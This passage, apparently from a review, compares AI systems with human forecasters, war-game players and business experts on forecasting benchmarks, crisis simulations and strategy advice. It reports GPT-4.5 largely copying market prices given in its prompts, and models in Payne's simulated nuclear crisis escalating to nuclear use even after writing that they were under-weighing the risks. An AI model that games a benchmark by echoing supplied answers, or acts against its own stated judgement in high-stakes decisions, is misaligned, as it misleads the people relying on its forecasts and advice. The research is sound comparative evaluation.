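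Good Judgment's criticism of the questions is harder to dismiss. Some market questions are about sports results or temperature records, which a system can study in databases much as it would for a dataset question. Developers also know what kinds of dataset question to expect, but the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, but Good Judgment's clients often want a range of possible values. The institute planned to update the dataset questions in fall 2026 and add questions that ask for a range.

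Some superforecasters had expected AI to win on ForecastBench but did not think it would mean much. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one respondent's warning that with enough attempts, some system would eventually beat the human score "by chance". This could happen when hundreds of entries compete against one fixed human score, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why 17 entries scored above the superforecasters on dataset questions in July.

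### Copying the market price

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system can do fairly well by repeating that price, which already combines the judgement of many people. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did almost exactly this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. The institute that runs ForecastBench reported this result, and also publishes a leaderboard for models that do not see the prices.

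Dominus calculated from 423,396 market forecasts that a forecaster who always submitted the market price it was shown would score 70.93 on the Brier Index. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that. The institute's own test models, which have no search tools, scored 51.5 without the price, barely above the score for always guessing 50 per cent. With the price they scored 68.1, which is lower than they would have scored by copying it.

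The superforecasters could see the prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their score of 75.6 and Cassi's 76.6 are both well above the copying level, but each could partly reflect luck. Dominus therefore tested 527 entries against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better.

With so many tests, a few entries would appear to beat the market by chance, so Dominus used a stricter threshold. Taken individually, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) appeared to beat the market. Dominus considers these individual results fair to report because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. This justification is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for ranking highly on many of the same questions, and luck could have affected both its selection and its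 result.

The test was also stricter than its description suggests. Dominus writes that no entry beat the price it "was handed", but the calculation uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate. When Dominus asked, the institute defended this standard by saying that systems with search tools can look up the latest price. Against the older price, Cassi and the superforecasters would both have larger advantages, and some of the 442 might no longer be significantly worse.

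A test on American interest rates suggests that some systems do depend on markets. Good Judgment reports that the Financial Times compared an AI system with market prices and superforecasters on Federal Reserve decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI did about as well as the market, and in explaining one forecast the AI wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100 per cent, while the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's dipped below 90. But a single correct forecast is weak evidence of better judgement, and Good Judgment chose the example.

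Trading profits are a more direct test, because traders make money only by finding wrong prices. Hindustan Times reports that a developer of Preseen, another forecasting system, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and that the start-up FutureSearch gained 6 per cent on $100,000 in about three months. These results are hard to explain by copying alone. However, people who lost money with similar systems have less reason to publicise it, and speed may explain much of the profit. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that a machine can search hundreds of small markets for mistakes that a person would not have time to find.

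Many strategic questions have no prediction market from which a system could copy a probability. For example, an appliance maker may want to know whether a rival will halve its heat pump prices, and no market covers that question. ForecastBench's market scores may overstate how much a system could help in such cases. Where a market does exist, copying from it may not matter to someone who only wants an accurate probability.

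### Live contests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. The results therefore need no difficulty adjustment and don't rely on a two-year-old human sample. The main comparison is between ten AI "bots" and ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their records on the site. The standard is similar to Tetlock's for superforecasters, though the Pro Forecasters may not all be superforecasters in his sense.

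In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of them. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

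The head-to-head score for an event that happens is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the bots' probability and p is the Pros' probability. If the Pros' probability was 80 per cent, a score of −20 means that the bots' probability was about 65 per cent, and a score of −1.25 means that it was about 79 per cent.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
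| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest season, so the two teams were practically level. That value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could have had a modest advantage. The best individual Pros were still ahead, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

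These results support the institute's claim of parity and avoid the main objections to it. The human forecasts were new, the Pros could confer, and the bots could not copy the Pros' forecasts. The bots could still look up market prices, as could the Pros. The Pros' large leads, which Good Judgment had cited as evidence for human forecasters, date from before 2026.

The Metaculus Cup is a more open contest with hundreds of entrants and about fifty questions a season. People came first and second in spring 2026, and Preseen's AI came third. Astral Codex Ten reports that during the summer Cup, forecasters on Metaculus gave bots a 15 per cent chance of winning. On 5 September an AI won for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

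The victory attracted more attention than the Pro comparison but is weaker evidence. The Cup has about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so the winner needs luck as well as skill. One of Preseen's systems was in 40th place partway through the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares the Cup to exhibition matches. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026).

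AI systems also did better than ordinary football fans in a contest at Trinity College Dublin to predict the 2026 World Cup. The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026) reports that, partway through the tournament, the AI systems averaged 158 points below a baseline from the betting odds, while the fans averaged 725 below it.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are sceptical of claims about superhuman AI, have predicted that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that chance limits how accurate anyone can be and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit. Parity in 2026 is consistent with their view, but also with AI improving steadily and having only just reached the human level. A clear and lasting AI lead in later seasons would be evidence against their prediction.

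### Models and complete forecasting systems

Most entries that match top forecasters are complete systems rather than language models on their own. Cassi's software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. The version that Bastani and colleagues describe also compared its answer with the market price and reconsidered if the two were far apart. This step improved its score by nearly 0.01 Brier points, more than half of the superforecasters' lead at the time.

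xAI used a much simpler method and tied with Cassi in January. It gave Grok the question, search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight forecasts. A capable model with good information may therefore need little else.

Metaculus tests this by running 65 bots with the same short prompt but different models. Each bot searches the news and combines five forecasts. The best of these simple bots came second of 96 entrants in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Elaborate systems had thus become more useful as models improved. Adding more bots to a team helped only up to a point. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the Pros, while the ten best were almost level with them.

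The simple bots were still clearly behind the best human forecasters in early 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models with a standard prompt would overtake its Pros by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated in November that general-purpose models were only about six months behind specialised systems. An ordinary chatbot may therefore not forecast as well as the system that won the Cup.

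### From forecasts to decisions

Forecasting and strategy both require judgement about an uncertain future, often with incomplete evidence, and many forecasts depend on what other people will choose. A forecaster predicting whether a government will call an early election, for example, has to consider what its leaders want and what they expect voters to do. Companies already pay for such predictions. Mantic, a forecasting start-up, gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

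Unlike a forecaster, the appliance maker has to choose an action. It needs to predict whether demand for heat pumps will grow, and also to compare what would happen if it built a factory, bought a rival or stayed out of the market. The Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten a year later thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they had no new measurements.

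Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose companies usually enter the heat pump market when demand is rising. A forecaster could correctly predict high profits for companies that enter, though rising demand would explain much of their success. The appliance maker needs to know how much difference its entry would make, but it can never observe both outcomes. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and continue playing. This will let them test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision in a simulated world, though real rivals may respond differently.

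Someone also has to decide which options and questions to consider. In trials at Good Judgment, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or missed the political context that made a subject important. Mantic's co-founder, Toby Shevlane, says the most advanced systems can now write their own questions. Both companies have products to sell, and the forecasting contests do not test question writing.

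Finally, a system can forecast well and still act badly on the forecast, for example by betting the wrong amount. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells software for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on World Cup matches and recorded their reasoning. It reports that 68 per cent of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own probabilities. It also reports that the agents bet against the outcome their reasoning most supported in 24 per cent of bets. Some of those bets may have been sensible, because an outcome with a 30 per cent chance is worth backing when the market price implies 20 per cent. The appliance maker would have a harder decision, because it has no market odds to compare with its forecast and may be able to afford only one factory.

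## War games and crisis decisions compared with national-security experts

Unlike forecasting questions, many questions about how to handle an international crisis never get an answer. Officers and officials practise handling crises in war games. Players take the roles of leaders or commanders, read about an imagined crisis and decide what to do. An umpire or a set of rules determines what happens next, and the players decide again.

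A war game records players' choices and their arguments for them. It seldom shows which choices were right, because the umpire's judgement or the designer's rules determine the consequences. If a team blockades a port and the umpire decides that the enemy backs down, that outcome reflects the umpire's opinion of blockades. Games with a winner, such as Diplomacy, have a clearer measure of success, but only because their rules define winning.

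### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

The most direct comparison with national-security experts is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government and academic research, and divided them into 48 teams. The players acted as senior American officials advising the president in a fictional crisis set in 2026. Small Chinese militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

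In the first move, each team chose one or more of seven orders on the use of force. The options included firing at nearby Chinese vessels, holding fire unless fired upon, and letting a new AI defence system pick targets, with or without a human deciding whether to fire. The second move was the same whatever a team had done in the first. The AI system had fired on the militia boats and caused heavy Chinese casualties, and teams chose from 14 responses, such as diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations and an attack. The researchers designed the game so that no action was best.

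GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game separately, writing a conversation among six officials and then filling in the team's form. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often human and simulated teams chose 16 of the 21 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. People and models also reacted alike to some changes in the story. Both changed their responses when China became more aggressive, and neither reacted measurably to whether the AI system was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time or 95 to 99 per cent.

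All three models were more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often let the AI system choose targets while a person decided when to fire. After the accident, all three models were more likely than the experts to increase arms production.

The models' discussions differed from the experts' more than their choices did. The simulated officials usually made one short statement each and rarely disagreed or responded to one another. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it continued even when the prompt stressed that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. In one of GPT-3.5's conversations, the officials promised to come back to an option and never did. GPT-4 wrote better discussions, and the researchers expected later models to improve further.

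Longer simulated discussions led the models to choose more actions and made passive orders, such as holding fire at all costs, less likely. The models' choices did not change significantly whether the researchers described every member of a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath". A model that is this insensitive to personality would be a poor guide to how a particular foreign leader might respond to a threat.

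### Predicting an opponent's next move

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, contains war-game questions that have right answers. It draws on more than 400,000 recorded battles from Miaosuan, an online war-gaming platform. The benchmark includes two kinds of questions about opponents, 420 in total. The first kind shows part of a player's behaviour and asks whether the player seeks or avoids risk, or prefers quick or long-term gains. The second describes the player's preferences and asks which of several moves the player would probably make next. An appliance maker predicting how a cautious rival will respond to its heat pumps faces the second kind of question.

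About 150 volunteers took part in the whole benchmark, divided into three levels. The general group had basic knowledge and little experience, the professional group were experienced players, and the elite group included national-level competitors and military strategy instructors.

| Group or model | Overall score on opponents | Recognising a preference for long-term gains | Predicting a cautious player's move |
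|---|---|---|---|
| Professional group | 85.7 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Elite group | 85.5 | 87.4 | 82.7 |
| General group | 77.9 | 72.8 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.1 | 84.0 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3 | 47.9 | 68.0 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.9 | 80.0 | 28.3 |

The best model finished 28.8 points behind the weakest human group. DeepSeek R1 was better than the general group at recognising players who valued long-term gains, but it scored only 21.9 at predicting what a cautious player would do, which is worse than guessing if those questions had four options each.

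The elite group did no better than the professionals, and beginners were not far behind. The questions therefore seem to test an ability that most people with some interest in war games have, and a model could match the human scores without reaching the level of a top strategist. The scores for recognising preferences also depend on whether the researchers labelled each player's character correctly.

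The gap was also large on 424 questions about maps and battlefield images. People averaged 79.9, and the best model, Doubao-v1, scored 58.2. On the questions that required judging the situation as a whole, people scored 85.9 and no model scored above 37.5. Some of this gap may be due to the models' trouble reading images rather than weak strategic judgement.

Yin and colleagues' results come from models that are now old. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and Qwen3 followed in April 2025. A later version of V3 ranked only ninth of twelve models in the GENSTRAT betting games, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Nobody appears to have put the same questions to those models.

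### Newer models and graduate students

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison that used better models but less experienced people. It gave six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, the same briefings and options as graduate students who had played four crisis simulations in class. Three simulations covered tensions in the Arctic, in the Middle East and around Taiwan, and the fourth covered the response to an American wildfire. Each group of students played one government, company or organisation. In every round, each group made an economic, a security and a political choice, each from three to six options.

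In the first round, Gemini made the same choice as the students 54 per cent of the time, Claude 53 per cent and Grok 25 per cent. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Choosing at random among three to six options would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so the models did little or no better than chance in that round.

Nobody knows how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, so the models' disagreements with the students do not show that the models chose badly. The simulations had 22 roles and produced 63 first-round decisions, about three per role, so each decision had only one human answer. Suppose student groups would split 60 to 40 between two options on a decision. Two groups would then agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always picked the more popular option would match a group 60 per cent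 of the time. Gemini may therefore have been about as close to the students in the first round as the students would have been to one another. Solopova and colleagues also caution that agreement does not measure the quality of a decision.

The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability, coordination and lower risk, and wrote little about outwitting an adversary.

### Crisis simulations without people

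Most crisis simulations involve only models. A well-known early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which tested five models. Each model played eight countries at once for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model in that study escalated at first and none de-escalated later. The original study's claim is less sweeping and makes an exception for GPT-4.

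Rivera and colleagues thought this unusual because people tend to be more cautious in similar war games, but those people had not played the same games as the models. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that scholars write more about how countries escalate than about how they make peace, and that the models picked up this emphasis in training. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts their design to more realistic conflicts and modern weapons in order to measure legal and moral risks.

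The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worked with the company Scale AI on a different kind of test. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 short scenarios. In one of them, a country has declared a border treaty void and its neighbour refuses to reopen the matter. The model has to advise the first country either to accept the border or to send troops into the disputed area. The researchers swapped the names of the countries to turn the 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions.

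Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also tended to give more forceful advice to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. These results show that a government's choice of model could affect the advice it gets, and that the advice can depend on which country is named. Neither finding shows that a model made an error, since countries differ in their allies and armed forces, and Jensen and colleagues say that their scenarios have no objectively correct answers. They suggest giving the same questions to scholars and foreign-policy professionals. All seven models tested are at least two years old.

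*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares eight models' choices in a simulated dispute over Greenland with what governments did in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015, rather than with the choices of human players. Those governments faced real dangers, which no war game can reproduce. But none of them faced this particular dispute, and some of their decisions were presumably bad.

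### A nuclear tournament in 2026

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a much more elaborate simulation with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, and an accident occasionally made an action more extreme than the model intended.

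The table shows the models' wins and losses against one another. It leaves out three games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

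GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and far more aggressive when it was about to run out of time. All six of its wins came in the eight deadline games, which would have about a 3 per cent chance of happening if deadlines made no difference. The deadline games also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. He also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about every finding.

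The rules explain much of the escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. All-out nuclear war counts as mutual destruction only if both sides launch in the same turn. A player who wants to win therefore has good reason to escalate and little reason to make concessions, though Payne calls the lack of concessions "puzzling". Claude evidently took the winning conditions into account, because it wrote in one game that its territorial lead put it "close to total victory".

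Another simulation supports this explanation. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models fought each other on a small grid where each could secretly build nuclear weapons. Rushing to launch them was the dominant strategy, which Ricci attributes largely to the launch rules rather than to a failure to understand deterrence. The sample of 54 matches was small and uneven.

The design of a simulation can also change how the same model behaves. GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's tournament and Solopova and colleagues' classroom exercises, and in the exercises it mostly wrote about cooperation. If experienced officers had played under Payne's rules, their choices would have shown how much of the escalation came from the models rather than the game.

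### Does differing from experts mean reasoning worse?

In Lamparth and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but that does not make it the best strategist. It was more willing than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels. It chose to fire 17 percentage points more often when the researchers included the president's priorities in its briefing, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. The researchers had also told the models to behave as much like human players as possible, so a difference from the experts is primarily a failure to imitate them. A model asked for its best advice might have chosen differently.

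Lamparth and colleagues say the models "can be" more aggressive than the experts, a weaker claim than Payne's statement that the study found them "significantly more aggressive." The result also depends on how the researchers classified the actions, which they acknowledge is subjective. In the second move, they counted diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory and the other 12 options, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo, as aggressive. A cautious team that wanted more information before acting could have received an aggressive score. By this measure, longer simulated discussions brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the human teams.

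The experts also disagreed with one another. About 65 per cent of the teams that took de-escalatory actions in the first move took aggressive ones in the second. All the participants had relevant knowledge or experience, but none had a record of success in a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, because there has never been one. Tetlock's research on political specialists showed that experience alone does not guarantee good judgement. When a model disagrees with a panel of experts, its choice may be wrong, equally reasonable, or based on something the experts missed.

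This uncertainty also makes it impossible to say that a model is better than the experts when it disagrees with them. But some faults are clear without an expert standard. A simulated human team should act differently if its members are sociopaths rather than pacifists, and a model that cannot tell what a cautious opponent is likely to do lacks a skill that every strategist needs. The evidence for both faults comes from models released between 2022 and early 2025, and newer models may no longer have them.

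### Persuasive arguments and sound choices

The models in Payne's tournament wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of which would be familiar to a student of nuclear strategy. He judges Claude's sophistication comparable to "graduate-level analysis", but no graduates played in the tournament for comparison.

Good analysis did not always lead to a matching decision. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but in the same turn it escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 correctly stated that its awareness of the situation was not improving its decisions, then carried on as before.

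Some of the most striking passages also drew heavily on the prompt. The briefing described the leader Gemini was playing as unpredictable, cunning and prone to dramatic gestures, and Gemini wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Payne compares this to Richard Nixon's "madman theory", the idea that leaders can gain an advantage by seeming irrational. Gemini showed some skill in applying the description to its situation, but it did not come up with the idea of acting like a madman unaided.

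The result of a game can also be a misleading measure of how well a model predicted its opponent. Just before one defeat, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might conceal a real attack, but it forecast only another nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then chose a final nuclear warning, which the game's accident rule turned into an all-out strike. Gemini's forecast of its opponent's choice was therefore close, although Payne treats the episode as a failure to act on a danger that Gemini had recognised.

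Researchers can check forecasts like this one more directly than any other part of the tournament, because they can compare each forecast with what the opponent did. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by an average of 85 points on a scale that reached 1,000, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Claude also won all six of those games against the other models. Military officers could make the same forecasts from the same information, so researchers could compare them fairly with the models without first agreeing on the right way to handle a nuclear crisis.

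## Strategic plans, advice and arguments judged by experts

Payne could check his models' forecasts against what their opponents did next. Most strategic plans cannot be checked this way, so researchers often ask experienced people to rate what a model has written. Investors and boards also have to judge plans before acting on them, so these studies resemble ordinary business practice. Their main weakness is that raters can score a plan highly just because it is well written.

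### Founders against GPT-3.5

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, compared GPT-3.5 with founders who had applied to a European start-up accelerator. The accelerator gave each company it accepted €30,000, office space and advice. From 309 applications, the researchers removed those that were incomplete or in the local language, then drew ten of the rest at random. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five.

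Each application described a problem, a solution, the market and a plan for reaching customers. GPT-3.5 received the founder's description of the problem and wrote the rest. A language model also corrected the grammar and spelling in the founders' plans so that mistakes would not count against them. Allen and McDonald mistakenly describe the plans GPT-3.5 wrote as "edited" by it.

The researchers recruited 250 evaluators online. All had invested through venture capital, private equity or groups of private investors, and they averaged five years of investment experience. Each evaluator rated all ten ideas, seeing at random either the founder's version or GPT-3.5's. The plans did not identify their writers.

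| Measure | Average for founders' plans | Difference for GPT-3.5's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Combined quality rating | – | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Evaluators who would accept the start-up | 57% | +5 percentage points |
| Evaluators who wanted an introduction | 51% | +3 percentage points |
| Stated likelihood of investing, from 0 to 100 | 46.7 | +2.6 points |

The advantage, 0.14 standard deviations, was small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a GPT-3.5 plan would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a founder's plan about 54 per cent of the time.

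GPT-3.5's advantage came entirely from the five rejected plans. Its versions of these scored 0.29 standard deviations above the founders' versions, which closed about half of the gap between rejected and accepted founders. For the five accepted plans, its versions scored the same as the founders' own, so GPT-3.5 matched the written plans of founders who had passed a selective screening. But the 2,500 ratings covered only ten ideas, five of them from accepted founders, so they don't establish how well the model would do on other ideas.

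The founders had also chosen the problem for the model, and noticing a problem that other people have missed may be the hardest part of starting a company. They were limited to plans they might have to carry out, while GPT-3.5 could propose a partnership with a national retailer whether or not any retailer would consider it.

The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that GPT-3.5 won because it wrote better. They corrected the writing mistakes in the founders' plans, and they point out that GPT-3.5's plans also scored higher on qualities other than writing, such as viability. However, correct prose can still be clumsy or badly organised, and people who like one thing about a piece of work tend to rate its other qualities more highly too (the halo effect). An evaluator who enjoyed reading a plan might therefore also have thought the business more viable.

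Csaszar and colleagues also found that the evaluators preferred the plans the accelerator had accepted, which suggests that their ratings were not random. But the accelerator's decisions were also expert opinions, so neither set of judgements shows which companies would have made money.

### Agreement with investors

The same paper tested whether a model could rate plans as investors do. Three to five venture capitalists or private investors had already scored each of 138 plans from a start-up competition at a leading business school. The model scored every plan three times on the judges' ten criteria, and the researchers averaged the results. The model's overall scores correlated with the judges' at 0.52, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the judges' scores. The correlation also held for plans submitted after the model's training data ended, so it probably did not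 depend on training data that covered the start-ups.

Whether a correlation of 0.52 is good depends on how much the judges agreed with one another. If four judges scored every plan and any two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.3, a fifth judge's scores would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the first four. The model would then predict the panel's opinion better than another investor would. If the correlation between any two judges were 0.5, the fifth judge's correlation with the average would be about 0.63, and the model would do worse than the investor. They would do equally well if the correlation between judges were about 0.38.

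Agreement also varied between criteria. It was strongest for the financial projections (0.57) and the team (0.46), and weakest for how innovative the idea was (0.21), whether the product met a real need (0.24) and the likely return on investment (0.25). A model that agrees with investors about the financial projections, but much less about the need for the product, could help to screen out careless applications but would be less useful for choosing a winner.

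Doshi and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare plans in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. According to Allen and McDonald, the team used GPT-4 to generate 60 start-up business models, had groups of language models compare them, and checked the results against strategy experts' views. The team then repeated the exercise with 60 real plans from an American university competition. The models' individual judgements were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings resembled the experts'.

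As with the Kickstarter forecasts, combining judgements helps most when the errors are unrelated. If each judgement is right 60 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of nine is right about 73 per cent of the time. But if a shared bias makes each judge right only 40 per cent of the time on certain pairs, a majority vote of nine lowers accuracy on those pairs to about 27 per cent. Models trained on similar text may well share biases, as may experts who attended similar business schools.

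Allen and McDonald object that studies of this kind mostly test a single attempt. A founder whose first plan fails has to write a second one, and none of these experiments tested that.

### The consultants who wrote better and answered worse

A field experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) is the clearest evidence that a well-written recommendation can be wrong. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), gave 758 of the firm's consultants realistic tasks and let some of them use GPT-4. On tasks such as developing ideas for a new product, graders rated the work of consultants with GPT-4 more than 40 per cent higher in quality than that of consultants without it.

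The researchers also wrote a business case with a correct answer. To find it, consultants had to combine information from different materials about the company, including figures and interview notes. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right recommendation than those without it, yet graders gave the GPT-4 users' write-ups higher scores.

If Dell'Acqua and colleagues had asked graders only about the write-ups, they would have concluded that GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on this case. They could see the problem because they knew the right answer. Nobody knew the right answer in the accelerator study, so if GPT-3.5's plans contained persuasive mistakes, those mistakes could have raised the ratings. The BCG result doesn't prove that this happened, but it means that higher ratings for a model's plan are weak evidence of a better strategy unless the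 evaluators have checked the plan against the facts.

The experiment tested consultants who used GPT-4, not GPT-4 alone, so some errors may have come from consultants trusting a confident answer too readily. Current models are much better at combining information from several documents and might well solve the case. They also write more persuasively, so their remaining mistakes may be harder for an evaluator to notice.

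### Fashionable advice

When many companies consult the same few models, a particular danger is that their plans will be wrong in the same way. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina tested for this in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2026). They had seven systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, choose between two opposite strategies, and each system made every choice 50 times.

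| Choice | What the models preferred |
|---|---|
| Offer something distinctive or compete on low cost | Distinctive products, overwhelmingly |
| Use technology to assist workers or to replace them | Assisting workers, consistently |
| Favour long-term or short-term performance | Long-term performance, almost always |
| Explore new markets or make the most of existing ones | The models differed, with ChatGPT strongly favouring new markets |

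The other three choices were between central and local control, competition and collaboration, and radical and gradual innovation. On most of the seven choices, the models' answers tended towards the same side. The article calls this pattern "trendslop" because the favoured options are those that sound modern and humane in business writing.

The researchers then tried to change GPT-5's answers by varying the prompt in more than 15,000 trials. They told it that it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised it a reward for success. None of this moved its preference for distinctive products or for assisting workers by as much as 2 per cent. Answers to the other five choices moved by 22 per cent on average, mostly because of the order of the options. Reversing the order alone made the favoured answer 19 per cent less likely.

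In another 15,000 trials, the researchers described the company, which might be a bank, a technology start-up, a hospital group or a traditional construction firm. Some descriptions were a single phrase and others were detailed. Adding this context changed the share of favoured answers by only 11 per cent on average, and sometimes increased it.

The sensitivity to order is a fault, since the best strategy for a company cannot depend on which option comes first in the question. The preferences are harder to judge. Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split as neutral, but if most companies would do better with a distinctive product, a good adviser should usually recommend one. Choosing the same option 50 times out of 50 may show only that the model is consistent. The article reports no answers from managers or consultants, who read the same business books and might have the same preferences.

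A perturbation test, which changes the facts of a case so that the right answer changes, would separate bias from good advice. The appliance maker could have the lowest costs in the industry and customers who choose heat pumps on price alone in one version, and high costs and unusually quiet pumps in the other. If a model recommends a distinctive product in both, its advice doesn't depend on the facts. GPT-5's advice changed little when it was given detailed company descriptions, which suggests that it might fail such a test, but those descriptions were not designed in pairs with opposite answers.

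When the researchers let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended pursuing both options at once. They consider this a trap, because a company that tries to be both cheap and distinctive may end up being neither. Their argument follows the strategy scholar Michael Porter, so it is also an expert opinion. They cite Walmart and Costco as companies that succeeded by keeping costs low. For some of the choices, however, combining the options is sensible, as it was in the Back Bay Battery simulation.

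That simulation also shows that a model's decisions can differ from its advice. The models' advice in the *Harvard Business Review* study almost always favored long-term performance, but GPT-5 put off research on supercapacitors when it ran the battery company itself.

Romasanta and colleagues attribute the bias to training text, in which articles praising innovation far outnumber accounts of efficient supply chains. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it. The bias could also come from the human ratings that developers use in training, if raters preferred the more appealing advice.

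### Rating arguments when nobody knows the answer

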